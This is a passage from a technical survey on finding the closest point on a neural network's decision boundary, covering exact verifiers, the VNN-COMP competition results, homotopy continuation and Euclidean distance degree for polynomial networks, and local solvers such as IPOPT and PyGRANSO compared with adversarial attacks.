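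Such a bound can still badly understate the distance. Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast bounds with exact distances on small networks that classify digits. When they measured distance by the largest pixel change, even the best bound was on average less than half the true distance.

### Bisection and an outward search

Many verifiers only check whether any input within a distance δ has another label. Bisecting δ then narrows down the distance to the decision boundary, as with repeated distance-limited attacks, except that a negative answer from a verifier proves that no such input exists.

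For the two-neuron network, the flip point at 3 gives an initial interval of 0 to 2.5 for the distance. The verifier finds no class change within 1.25 or 1.875, but within 2.19 it finds one at an input beyond −1.5. The distance is therefore between 1.875 and 2.19. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.001 takes at most 12 verifier calls in total.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its sum, then corrects it. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a solver using a simpler logical encoding may try both states of every neuron. Reluplex delays this case-splitting and can often avoid it, although its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

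GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), instead works outwards from the input. It starts in the region that contains x and lists that region's sides and any flip points inside it, with their distances from x. It always processes the nearest item on the list. If that item is a side, the algorithm enters the neighbouring region and adds that region's sides and flip points to the list. If it is a flip point, the search ends.

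When GeoCert starts from 0.5 in the two-neuron network, its list contains the side at 0, which is 0.5 away, and the flip point at 3, which is 2.5 away. GeoCert crosses the side and adds the flip point at −1.5, which is 2.0 away. This is now the nearest item, so it is the answer. No closer flip point can be missing from the list, because the straight line to it would cross only sides that are closer still, and GeoCert would already have processed them.

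The distance to the next item is always a certified lower bound, so stopping early still gives a useful result. In the example, the bound is first 0.5 and then 2.0. However, GeoCert must visit the regions closer than the nearest flip point, and there may be a vast number of them for an image with hundreds of pixels.

### How far an attack overshoots

Proved distances can test an attack without relying on other attacks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini and Wagner attack this way. Their digit classifier had three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They also trained a second version to resist attacks. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they started from the distance the attack found and bisected with Reluplex until the interval containing the smallest distance was shorter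 than 0.001.

Many searches ran out of time. The averages below cover only those that finished:

| Network | Distance | Finished | Attack | Proved minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Attack-resistant | Largest change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | Sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
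| Attack-resistant | Sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Apart from the row with six cases, the attack's average distance was fairly close to the proved minimum. In many individual cases, though, the proved minimum was 30% or 40% shorter. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the first gradient steps, which led away from the closest example and towards a worse local minimum, as in the two-neuron network. A small initial step towards the closest example corrected the search, but random steps did not help much. This also weakens the case for using random restarts instead of the network homotopy to save computation.

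The finished cases may not be typical. On the ordinary network, with distance measured as the largest change, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished cases and about 0.078 for the others. The averages also rest on less evidence than 90 separate images would provide, because all 90 cases came from the same ten images and errors for different target digits often occurred together. They don't cover Euclidean distance, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used. Still, they are direct evidence that a good local search can substantially overstate the shortest distance, even on a tiny network.

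The proofs also show whether training against attacks moved the boundary or only made it harder to find. In the 35 cases where the proof finished on both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. The distance fell in seven of these cases, by 12.8% on average, so the defence made some predictions easier to change.

### From MNIST to current verifiers

Tjeng and colleagues soon extended exact verification to much larger networks. For the digit network with 4,804 neurons, they got exact answers for all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processors. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 4.38% of the images were misclassified or could be made so, while a standard distance-limited attack found 4.11%. For a version trained to withstand changes of 0.4, the exact figure for changes of that size was 48.98%, but the attack found only 39.22%, missing nearly 10% of the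 images.

They also verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, reaching their 1,200-second time limit on only 0.31% of the images. The network had been trained to make its robustness easier to prove, which helps explain this success, so we shouldn't expect the same from an ordinary network of that size.

The strongest verifiers now combine fast linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. They compute a bound like the one from the triangle, and if it is too weak, they split an undecided neuron into its two states and compute tighter bounds for each. The annual verification competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks.

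The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A much simpler program that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting settled 1,551, so nearly half the cases did not need an exact search.

The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks. The time limits for the sentence classifiers, VGG-16 and certified-training networks are per case, and the last two are averages:

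| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% |
| Certified-training image networks | Not listed | 360 s | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% |
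| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 100% |

These percentages do not measure how often a random image can be settled. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple bound could already verify. VGG-16 looks easy partly because some of its 18 cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are far smaller but harder, because their attention layers use more complicated functions than ReLU.

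α,β-CROWN was run on the full test sets for six image networks that had been trained to make their robustness easier to prove. Each network had 10,000 test cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or about 5%. The share was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network where each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

General-purpose integer programming still works on a smaller scale. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested 160 problems on digit and clothing images, using networks with two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons and a time limit of 300 seconds. They often found adversarial examples sooner by removing many weights, solving the problem for the sparser network, and checking each solution on the original. An example that passes the check gives a valid upper bound on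 the distance. A failed search proves nothing about the original network, because the two networks have different boundaries.

Verifiers in the competition check whether a property holds within a fixed region, which is easier than finding the shortest distance. Bisection needs about a dozen such checks per image, at radii that approach the one where the answer changes. The checks are probably hardest near that radius, since Tjeng and colleagues found that attacks were far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the true distance was close to the permitted radius. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is an interval for the distance instead of a single value.

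Computer arithmetic also limits what "exact" means. Two classes tie at a flip point, so a tiny rounding error can put it on either side of the boundary. Ladner and colleagues report that different software running the same network may classify counterexamples very close to the limit differently. The competition therefore did not penalise programs for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by up to 10⁻⁴, but it did not accept such counterexamples as refuting another program's proof.

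Verifiers can contain mistakes. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than the winner. But the benchmark mostly excludes images that attacks can cause to be misclassified, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

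The binary encoding does not cover the erf networks of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, but programs such as α,β-CROWN can also bound smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid. Similar bounds for erf could certify lower limits on the distances in those networks. For polynomial activations, Alexandr and colleagues solve the KKT equations for all their isolated roots, without using the regions.

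## Finding every candidate point for polynomial networks

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks work through linear regions. A network whose activation functions are polynomials, such as u² or u³, has no such regions, but its logits are polynomials in the inputs. The KKT equations

p − x + λ∇g(p) = 0 and g(p) = 0

are then polynomial equations too. Alexandr and colleagues use this to compute all their isolated solutions, meaning those with no other solutions arbitrarily close by. If the closest flip point is one of them, comparing the distances of the real solutions identifies it.

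With several classes, they solve the equations once for each rival and keep the nearest result. They can ignore the other classes each time because, as they proved, the nearest tie over all rivals is always a flip point. This saves a lot of work because it lowers the upper bound on the number of isolated solutions, which by Bézout's theorem is the product of the equations' degrees. With ten classes and quadratic logits, each system has eight fewer equations of degree 3, so the bound falls by a factor of 3⁸ = 6,561.

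### Following every root

Complete homotopy continuation starts from a system G with known solutions and deforms it into the target system F:

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z), with t running from 0 to 1.

Here z holds all the unknowns, p and λ, and γ is a random complex number. Each solution of G starts a path, and the program follows every path. The standard choice of G, which *96120* (2019) calls a total degree homotopy, has as many solutions as Bézout's bound allows. *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) describes a refinement, the polyhedral homotopy of Huber and Sturmfels, which accounts for which terms occur in the equations and often needs far fewer paths.

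One equation is enough to show a step. Alexandr and colleagues illustrate the method by deforming z³ − 1 = 0 into z³ − 4z² + 8z − 8 = 0, whose roots are 2 and 1 ± √3i. With γ = 1, this gives

H(z, t) = z³ − 4tz² + 8tz − 1 − 7t.

On the path that starts at z = 1, the tangent has slope

dz/dt = −(∂H/∂t) / (∂H/∂z) = 3/3 = 1.

Following the tangent to t = 0.1 predicts z = 1.1, where H is 0.027 instead of zero. One Newton step subtracts H/(∂H/∂z) = 0.027/3.55 from z, giving z = 1.0924, where H is about 0.0002. Further steps lead to the root 2, and the other two paths lead to the complex roots. If Newton's method fails to converge, the program takes a shorter step along the tangent.

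Complex numbers are needed even if only real solutions matter. Deforming z² − 1 = 0 into z² + 1 = 0 with γ = 1 gives z² = 1 − 2t, so the two roots meet at zero when t = ½, where the tangent has infinite slope. With γ = i, the roots move along the unit circle, from 1 to i and from −1 to −i, and never meet. For almost every choice of γ, the paths do not meet before t = 1.

For g(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 4)/4 + 0.5, the network homotopy lost the flip point it was following when two real roots met at x = 1. These roots continue as complex numbers and end at about 1.04 ± 0.63i. Complete continuation follows all three roots, so it finds the only flip point, at about −4.08. Its disadvantage is the number of paths it must follow.

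### The Euclidean distance degree

A critical point is a point on the boundary where the displacement from the input is parallel to the gradient. The Euclidean distance (ED) degree, introduced in *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* (2013), is the number of complex critical points for a generic input, meaning any input outside an exceptional set of measure zero. It counts only points where the boundary is smooth.

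A flat boundary has ED degree 1, a circle has 2, and an ellipse or hyperbola generally has 4. A parabola has 3. For b = a² and the input (0, 1.5), the three candidates are the points (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0) found earlier. The ED degree also depends on how the distance weights the features. Unequal weights turn a circle into an ellipse, which raises its ED degree from 2 to 4. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (2026) treats weighted distances separately.

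For a network with one hidden layer, activation uᵈ and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)],

where m is the number of inputs or of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. The number of neurons matters because h neurons respond to at most h directions in the input space. Along all other directions, the boundary continues unchanged and the closest flip point agrees with the input.

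For 784 pixels and at least as many neurons, m is 784. Degree 2 then gives 1,568 critical points, but degree 3 gives 3(2⁷⁸⁴ − 1), or about 3 × 10²³⁶, which is too many for any computer to follow a path to each one.

The quadratic case is so much easier because λ can be the only unknown. The logit difference has the form g(p) = pᵀAp + bᵀp + c, where A is a symmetric matrix. If we rotate the inputs to line up with A's eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are sᵢ, the first KKT equation gives

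pᵢ = (xᵢ − λbᵢ) / (1 + 2λsᵢ).

Substituting this into g(p) = 0 leaves a single equation in λ. Multiplying through by the squared denominators gives a polynomial equation of degree 2m for generic weights, and each root gives one critical point.

Depth raises the degree quickly. With s hidden layers, the logits have degree D = dˢ, and if every layer is at least as wide as the input, the formula holds with D in place of d and the number of inputs n in place of m. Narrower layers lower the count. Alexandr and colleagues computed some examples numerically, and the last column applies the wide-layer formula for comparison:

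| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation degree | ED degree | Wide-layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 333 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 81 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 328 | 456 |

Placing the narrow layer first reduces the ED degree most. With two neurons in the first layer, the boundary depends on only two directions, and the formula for two inputs gives an ED degree of exactly 81. The digit network of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary has 100 inputs and 12 hidden layers of at least 100 neurons. If its activation function were squaring, its ED degree would be about 10³⁶¹.

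Most of these critical points are not real. Alexandr and colleagues studied random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. For a fixed number of inputs n, the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2) as the degree d increases, whereas the complex count grows like dⁿ. With a single input, the expected number is exactly d/√(2d − 1), or about 7 real points out of 100 for degree 100. Training may change these figures. Having few real points also doesn't shorten the computation, because every path must be followed to find out which ones end at real points.

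### A hyperbola with a double root

Alexandr and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two neurons that square their sums. Its decision boundary is the hyperbola

−8a² − 2ab + 3b² − 6a − 2b = 0,

which we can also write as (3a + b + 1)² − (a + 2b)² = 1. At the input (−2, 0), the logits are 35 and 55, so the second class leads by 20. The KKT system consists of three quadratic equations in a, b and λ. A total degree homotopy therefore follows eight paths, but since the ED degree is 4, half of them run off to infinity for a generic input.

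This example is small enough to solve by hand. Setting

3a + b + 1 = (w + 1/w)/2 and a + 2b = (w − 1/w)/2

satisfies the equation of the hyperbola for every nonzero w, so each w gives one boundary point. The derivative of the squared distance from (−2, 0) is zero when

w⁴ + 4w³ − 8w − 5 = (w + 1)²(w² + 2w − 5) = 0.

The roots are −1, which counts twice, and −1 ± √6:

| w | Critical point | Distance from (−2, 0) |
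|---|---|---|
| −3.449 | (−0.832, −0.374) | 1.226 |
| −1 (double) | (−0.8, 0.4) | 1.265 |
| 1.449 | (−0.048, 0.214) | 1.964 |

The closest flip point is therefore (−0.832, −0.374). The double root splits or disappears as soon as the input moves a little to the left or right:

| Input | Distances of the real critical points |
|---|---|
| (−1.9, 0) | 1.131, 1.864 |
| (−2, 0) | 1.226, 1.265 (double), 1.964 |
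| (−2.1, 0) | 1.321, 1.357, 1.362, 2.063 |

From (−2.1, 0), the double root splits into a local minimum at 1.357 and a local maximum at 1.362. A local solver can stop at the minimum and return a distance almost 3% too long. From (−1.9, 0), the two points are a complex pair, so this local minimum no longer exists.

The ED discriminant is the set of inputs at which two critical points merge. Here it is a degree-6 curve made up of the boundary's centres of curvature. At the boundary point (−0.8, 0.4), for instance, the boundary curves towards the input with a radius of curvature of 1.265, which equals the distance from that point to the input. The path in the network homotopy on the parabola split because the discriminant moved with the boundary and crossed the input.

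Alexandr and colleagues describe the discriminant as separating inputs that are easier to verify from harder ones. This is a fair description for local solvers, which have more points where they can stop when there are more real critical points. But the method Alexandr and colleagues use follows the same number of paths on both sides of the discriminant and has trouble mainly near it, where solutions almost coincide.

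The ED degree itself can also fall for special network weights. Slightly different biases turn this hyperbola into two crossing lines, with ED degree 2. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small quadratic network with a penalty that favours such boundaries, and its boundary moved close to a pair of crossing lines. They report that this lowers the ED degree from 4 to 2, but the degree falls only if the boundary is exactly a pair of crossing lines. A hyperbola close to that shape still has four critical points.

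### Tests on small networks

To check that the method never certifies a false distance, Alexandr and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples. Each network had eight inputs, two classes and one hidden layer. For half of the 160 test cases, they trained the network to misclassify a point at 98–100% of the permitted distance, which was 0.2 or 0.5. The inputs and their labels were random.

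The verifier correctly found that the label could change in all 80 planted cases, although its true failure rate on such cases could still be almost 4%. It also found that the label could change in 34 of the 80 other cases, where either answer could be correct. The test can miss an error in the distance, because a verifier that doesn't find the closest flip point still passes if it finds another within the permitted distance.

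The average times per case were:

| Neurons | Activation degree | ED degree from the formula | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.04–0.05 s |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 0.03 s |
| 6 | 3 | 189 | 5.4–5.8 s |
| 10 | 3 | 765 | 4.5–4.6 s |

Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call the ED degree a good indicator of the time needed for an exact solution. The jump from quadratic to cubic networks agrees with this, but the cubic network with 189 critical points took longer than the one with 765. This is probably because the solver used a start system for general cubics in eight variables, so hundreds of paths diverged to infinity in the narrower network. Solving the problem only in the six directions that affect the neurons' outputs would avoid this.

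A huge ED degree does not make every proof hard. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) developed a branch-and-bound verifier and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. Like the ReLU verifiers, it can rule out a whole region with one bound, without listing the critical points inside it.

### Self-attention modules

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, normally contain a softmax function. Alexandr and colleagues studied "lightning" self-attention, which leaves it out:

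φ(X) = VX(XᵀAX).

Each column of X represents one item in a sequence, and V and A are weight matrices. The outputs are cubic polynomials in the entries of X, so a classifier with a linear output layer has a cubic decision boundary. The modules had between 4 and 10 input numbers:

| Input numbers | ED degrees found | General cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–39 | 45 |
| 6 | 7–143 | 189 |
| 8 | 7–479 | 765 |
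| 9 | 7–895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 7–1,155 | 3,069 |

The ED degree depends on the shape of the input as well as its size. For an input of ten numbers, the largest ED degree was 117 when they were arranged as five items of two numbers each, and 1,155 when they were arranged as two items of five. Lowering the rank of A reduces the ED degree.

Following all the paths for a general cubic worked badly here because most of them ran off to infinity, causing numerical problems that made the solver lose valid solutions. Alexandr and colleagues therefore used monodromy, which needs only one known solution. They chose a random complex point p, a multiplier λ and random weights, then set an output bias so that g(p) = 0. Setting the input to x = p + λ∇g(p) makes p a critical point. This resembles the bias shift in the network homotopy, except that the input can also change.

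The program then moves the weights and the input around a closed loop and follows the solution, which can lead to a new solution. For example, in the equation z² = c, if c travels once round the unit circle from 1 back to 1, z moves from 1 to −1. The program repeats such loops until they produce no new solutions. This stopping rule is a heuristic, so the ED degrees in the table could in principle be too low.

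They also counted the real critical points for a module with four input numbers and ED degree 17, at 15,000 inputs on each of several plane slices through the input space. The count was always odd, because non-real solutions come in pairs, and it was nine in one region. They give running times for the feedforward networks but not for the attention computations.

### What path tracking must get right

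Losing a solution is the most dangerous error, because if the lost solution is the closest flip point, the program returns the next closest and certifies a distance that is too large. The program can lose a solution when two paths pass close to each other. The predicted point may land nearer the wrong path, and Newton's method then converges to that path, so the program finds one solution twice and misses the other.

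*Certified numerical homotopy tracking* (2009) noted that existing software followed paths by heuristics even though the theory was rigorous, and gave an algorithm with a guarantee. Duff and Lee (2024), in *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method*, enclose the path using interval arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. The enclosure contains exactly one solution at every t, which rules out a jump to another path. Lee (2025), in *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking*, bounds the number of steps in terms of the path's length and reduces the overhead.

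Checking only the endpoints takes less computation. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) describes a function for this in HomotopyContinuation.jl, the software that Alexandr and colleagues use. The function proves that an approximate solution lies near a true one, but not that the list of solutions is complete. For a network with one hidden layer, the ED degree formula can help prove that it is. A quadratic network with m = 8 has at most 16 isolated, nonsingular critical points, so finding 16 distinct certified solutions proves that none of these is missing. If the program finds only 15, the weights may be special or a path may have failed.

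The program must also identify the real solutions. Alexandr and colleagues accept a solution if its imaginary part is below a chosen tolerance. In the hyperbola example, moving the input from (−2, 0) to the right by one millionth turns the double root into a complex pair with imaginary parts of up to about 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program would wrongly accept both. This would do no harm here because the closest flip point is nearer to the input, but in other cases it could make the computed distance too short. If the tolerance is too strict, the program could reject a real solution because of rounding error and make the distance too long.

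Some inputs have no isolated critical points. *A Morse theoretic approach to non-isolated singularities and applications to optimization* (2020) explains that when the input is the centre of a circle, every point on the circle is a critical point. Moving the input slightly leaves two isolated critical points. The distance to the boundary changes by at most the length of the move, so subtracting that length from the new distance gives a lower bound on the original distance. The same method works for double roots.

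The method fails if the closest flip point is a sharp corner where the gradient is zero. For example, the curve b³ = a² has such a corner at (0, 0), which is the closest boundary point to (0, −1). The KKT equations have no real solution for this input, so the method finds no candidate. Points with zero gradient need a separate check, although they do not occur for generic weights.

The equations also omit limits on the inputs, such as the requirement that pixel values lie between black and white. Removing these limits cannot increase the minimum distance, so the result is still a valid lower bound, but the closest point may not be a permitted image.

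## Constrained solvers on larger image networks

Listing every critical point is feasible only for very small networks. With millions of weights, a general-purpose solver can still find a local solution, but each step can be slow. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, tested how far the interior-point solver IPOPT can go. They trained six MNIST classifiers with 167,000 to 274 million weights and at least 95% accuracy. Each network takes all 784 pixels as input and has smooth tanh or sigmoid activations. For a digit image x and a chosen wrong digit t, IPOPT solves

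minimise ‖p − x‖₁ subject to y = NN(p) and y_t ≥ 0.6,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and y holds the ten softmax scores.

The point p lies beyond the decision boundary, because its score of 0.6 for digit t leaves at most 0.4 for any other digit. The logit of t therefore exceeds every other logit by at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The straight line from x to p crosses the boundary before it reaches p, so the computed distance from x to p is an upper bound on the distance to the closest flip point.

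The constraint also uses the softmax score, which is nearly flat far from the boundary. An equivalent constraint on the logits would avoid this:

f_t − ln(sum of exp(f_k) over all k other than t) ≥ ln 1.5

The sum of absolute changes has kinks, which IPOPT cannot handle directly. The usual remedy is to write each change as a difference of two nonnegative numbers, pᵢ − xᵢ = vᵢ − wᵢ, and minimise the sum of all the vᵢ and wᵢ. At the minimum, one number in each pair is zero, because otherwise subtracting the smaller number from both would lower the sum.

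### Full-space and reduced-space forms

In the full-space form, the solver treats the sum and output of every neuron as unknowns. Each layer adds two sets of equations,

uᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and yᵢ = φ(uᵢ),

where φ is the activation function. For the chain of two erf neurons from the digit section, the equations are u₁ = 2x, y₁ = erf(u₁), u₂ = 2y₁ and y₂ = erf(u₂). Each equation is simple, and the solver may violate them during the search as long as they hold at the end.

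The reduced-space form keeps only the input and the final scores as unknowns and treats the network as one function, here y₂ = erf(2 erf(2x)). The solver sends this function an input and receives its value and derivatives. The problem then stays the same size however large the network is:

| Form | Variables | Constraints | Nonzero entries in the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space, 167,000 weights | 3,000 | 2,000 | 171,000 |
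| Full space, 274 million weights | 84,000 | 82,000 | 275 million |
| Reduced space, any of the networks | 2,000 | 805 | 10,000 |

IPOPT also needs second derivatives. For ten scores and 784 pixels, the network has ten matrices of size 784 × 784, with about six million entries in total. But the KKT system uses only their weighted sum, with the multipliers λ as weights. Parker and colleagues therefore add a final layer that computes the single number

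s(p) = λ₁NN₁(p) + … + λ₁₀NN₁₀(p)

and differentiate it twice. The multipliers are constant during this step, so the result is the required sum. For example, suppose a network has outputs a² and ab, with multipliers 2 and 3. Then s = 2a² + 3ab, and its second derivatives are 4 for a twice, 3 for a and b, and 0 for b twice. The program never has to build the separate matrices.

### Running times

The library *MathOptAI.jl*, which Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, describe, connects the network to the solver. A GPU can evaluate the reduced-space network and its derivatives, while IPOPT itself runs on the CPU. The table gives solve times, with the number of iterations in brackets:

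| Weights | Full space, CPU | Reduced space, CPU | Reduced space, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s (290) | 3 s (28) | 2 s (28) |
| 1 million | 348 s (1,157) | 4 s (43) | 4 s (43) |
| 5 million | 11,536 s (2,110) | 10 s (77) | 5 s (67) |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s (147) | 12 s (149) |
| 70 million | over 5 hours | 58 s (80) | 8 s (82) |
| 274 million | over 5 hours | 45 s (31) | 3 s (28) |

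At 5 million weights, the reduced-space form is more than 1,000 times faster than the full-space form. It needs about 1/27 as many iterations, and each takes about 1/40 of the time. The full-space solve spends over 99% of its time inside IPOPT, probably factorising the large KKT matrix. The reduced-space solve spends most of its time on second derivatives, which a GPU computes quickly. The paper reports a ninefold speed-up from the GPU at 274 million weights, although its listed times of 45 and 3 seconds give a speed-up of about fifteenfold.

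The largest network is faster to solve than the one with 18 million weights because it needs far fewer iterations. Each table entry seems to come from a single solve, so another image could change this order. Time per iteration is a better guide to scaling. With the GPU, it rises only from 0.07 to about 0.1 seconds, although the largest network has 1,600 times as many weights as the smallest.

The full-space form may still improve. When a solver factorises its KKT matrix, many entries that were zero become nonzero. For the network with 18 million weights, the matrix has 18 million nonzero entries and its factors have 65 million. Parker, Garcia and Bent (2026), in *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems*, avoid most of these extra entries by eliminating the neurons one layer at a time. In the two-neuron chain at x = 0.5, a change dx changes u₁ by 2dx, y₁ by 0.83dx, u₂ by 1.66dx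 and y₂ by 0.11dx. The solver gets each change by multiplying the previous one, so it never has to factorise a layer's weight matrix.

This method solved ten KKT systems for the same MNIST problem 1.7 times faster with 5 million weights and 2.9 times faster with 18 million, but more slowly with 1 million. With 18 million weights, each system still took about 4.4 seconds on one processor. A whole reduced-space iteration took 0.4 seconds in the earlier study, but that study used a machine with 128 processor cores, so the comparison is rough.

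### Different answers for the same network

For the network with 5 million weights, the full-space solve ended at a distance of 6.1 and the reduced-space solve at 5.9. Both address the same problem, so 6.1 cannot be the global minimum. The 5.9 may not be either, because both solvers are local.

The hardware may also affect the answer. On the network with 18 million weights, the reduced-space form reached a distance of 4.7 on the CPU and 4.8 with the GPU. Rounding may exaggerate this gap, but tiny differences in arithmetic can lead a local search to a different solution. On the two smallest networks, every version reached 3.3, though the solutions may not change the same pixels.

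A global solver would have to rule out closer points throughout a region, which requires bounds on the network's output. In reduced space, the solver receives only values and derivatives at individual points, which don't provide such bounds. Parker and colleagues suggest computing the bounds with methods from neural-network verifiers. Until that is done, running the solver from several starting points and keeping the shortest distance is a quick safeguard against missing a closer point, at least when each solve takes three seconds.

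### Networks and distances with kinks

IPOPT is designed for functions whose gradients change gradually. At a ReLU neuron's kink, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a tangent on one side can be a poor approximation on the other. The usual stopping test, which checks whether the slope is small, can also fail near kinks. For example, |x| has its minimum at zero, but its slope is −1 everywhere to the left and 1 everywhere to the right, so a solver using this test may never stop, even very close to the minimum.

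One option is to rewrite relu exactly without a kink. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, split a neuron's sum u into two nonnegative numbers:

u = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0

For u = −2, the only solution is p = 0 and q = 2, so the output y is 0. In practice, IPOPT allows pq to exceed 0 by at most 10⁻⁵, so every solution matches the real network almost exactly. If no neuron in the solution is at its kink and a standard regularity condition holds, the solution is also the best one in its linear region. In the two-neuron network g(x) = 3 − relu(x) − 2·relu(−x), the flip point at x = 3 meets these conditions, although the one at x = −1.5 is closer to the input 0.5.

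Li and colleagues applied this form to a distance-limited problem, finding the smallest logit difference when each input value may change by at most a fixed amount. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 0.03, IPOPT's result was on average 0.003 above the exact minimum, compared with 0.204 for a standard gradient attack. The attack took about 0.002 seconds per image, while IPOPT often needed several seconds and sometimes much longer, so the attack could have restarted thousands of times while IPOPT ran. The same constraints would work for the closest flip point if the solver minimised distance and required the two logits to be equal.

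PyGRANSO instead works with the kinks directly. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022) introduced it in *NCVX* as a PyTorch version of an earlier MATLAB solver, with automatic gradients and GPU support. It requires functions to be differentiable only almost everywhere. At each step, it replaces the constraints with tangents and the objective with a quadratic model, whose curvature it estimates from successive gradients. A line search then chooses how far to move. To decide when to stop, PyGRANSO checks whether some weighted average of gradients from nearby points is close to zero. For |x|, the gradients on either side of the kink are −1 and 1, so equal weights give exactly zero.

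### PyGRANSO and the FAB attack

A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, each with a lower and an upper limit. In 2023, Liang and colleagues combined these 6,144 limits into one constraint. They list the amount by which each value falls outside its limits and require the Euclidean length of this list to be zero. For example, with limits of 0 and 1, the values 1.3, −0.4 and 0.5 fall outside by 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the combined violation is 0.5. An interior-point method couldn't use this constraint, because the violation is never negative and so the permitted set has no strict interior. PyGRANSO can use it, and in their example it converged much faster with the combined constraint.

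They also modified how the solver minimises the largest change to any input. The gradient of this distance usually has only one nonzero entry, so each step would adjust very few values. Instead, the solver minimises a number t and requires every input to change by at most t. For each image, it makes ten short runs from random starts, then continues from the most promising one.

The comparison used 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a 100-class version of ImageNet, with networks trained to resist attacks. The numbers are mean distances:

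| Data | Distance | FAB | PyGRANSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sum of changes | 13.92 | 12.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Sum of changes | 435.4 | 408.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Euclidean | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Largest change | 0.028 | 0.029 |

PyGRANSO has a clear advantage only for the sum of changes. For Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the mean improvement was 0.019, and the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.25 across images. With 88 images, an improvement this small could easily be due to chance. Given the large spread, one method evidently found a much closer point than the other on some images, so running both and keeping the shorter distance should help.

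These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Cinà and colleagues later found several attacks that return shorter Euclidean distances than FAB. PyGRANSO's tolerance was also loose. It accepted total constraint violations of up to 0.01, so a single input value could in principle change by 0.04 when the limit was 0.03. Checking the label at the solution and measuring the actual change would catch such errors.

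In another test, Liang and colleagues checked whether the solver had missed closer points. For 60 CIFAR-10 images, they computed the shortest distance r with the ℓ₈ norm, the eighth root of the sum of the eighth powers of the changes. They then ran a distance-limited search with a radius of 0.8r. This search should never succeed if r is the shortest distance, but it succeeded on four images. Apart from any effect of the tolerances, r was therefore at least 25% too long for those four. With the ℓ₁.₅ norm, the search succeeded on one image.

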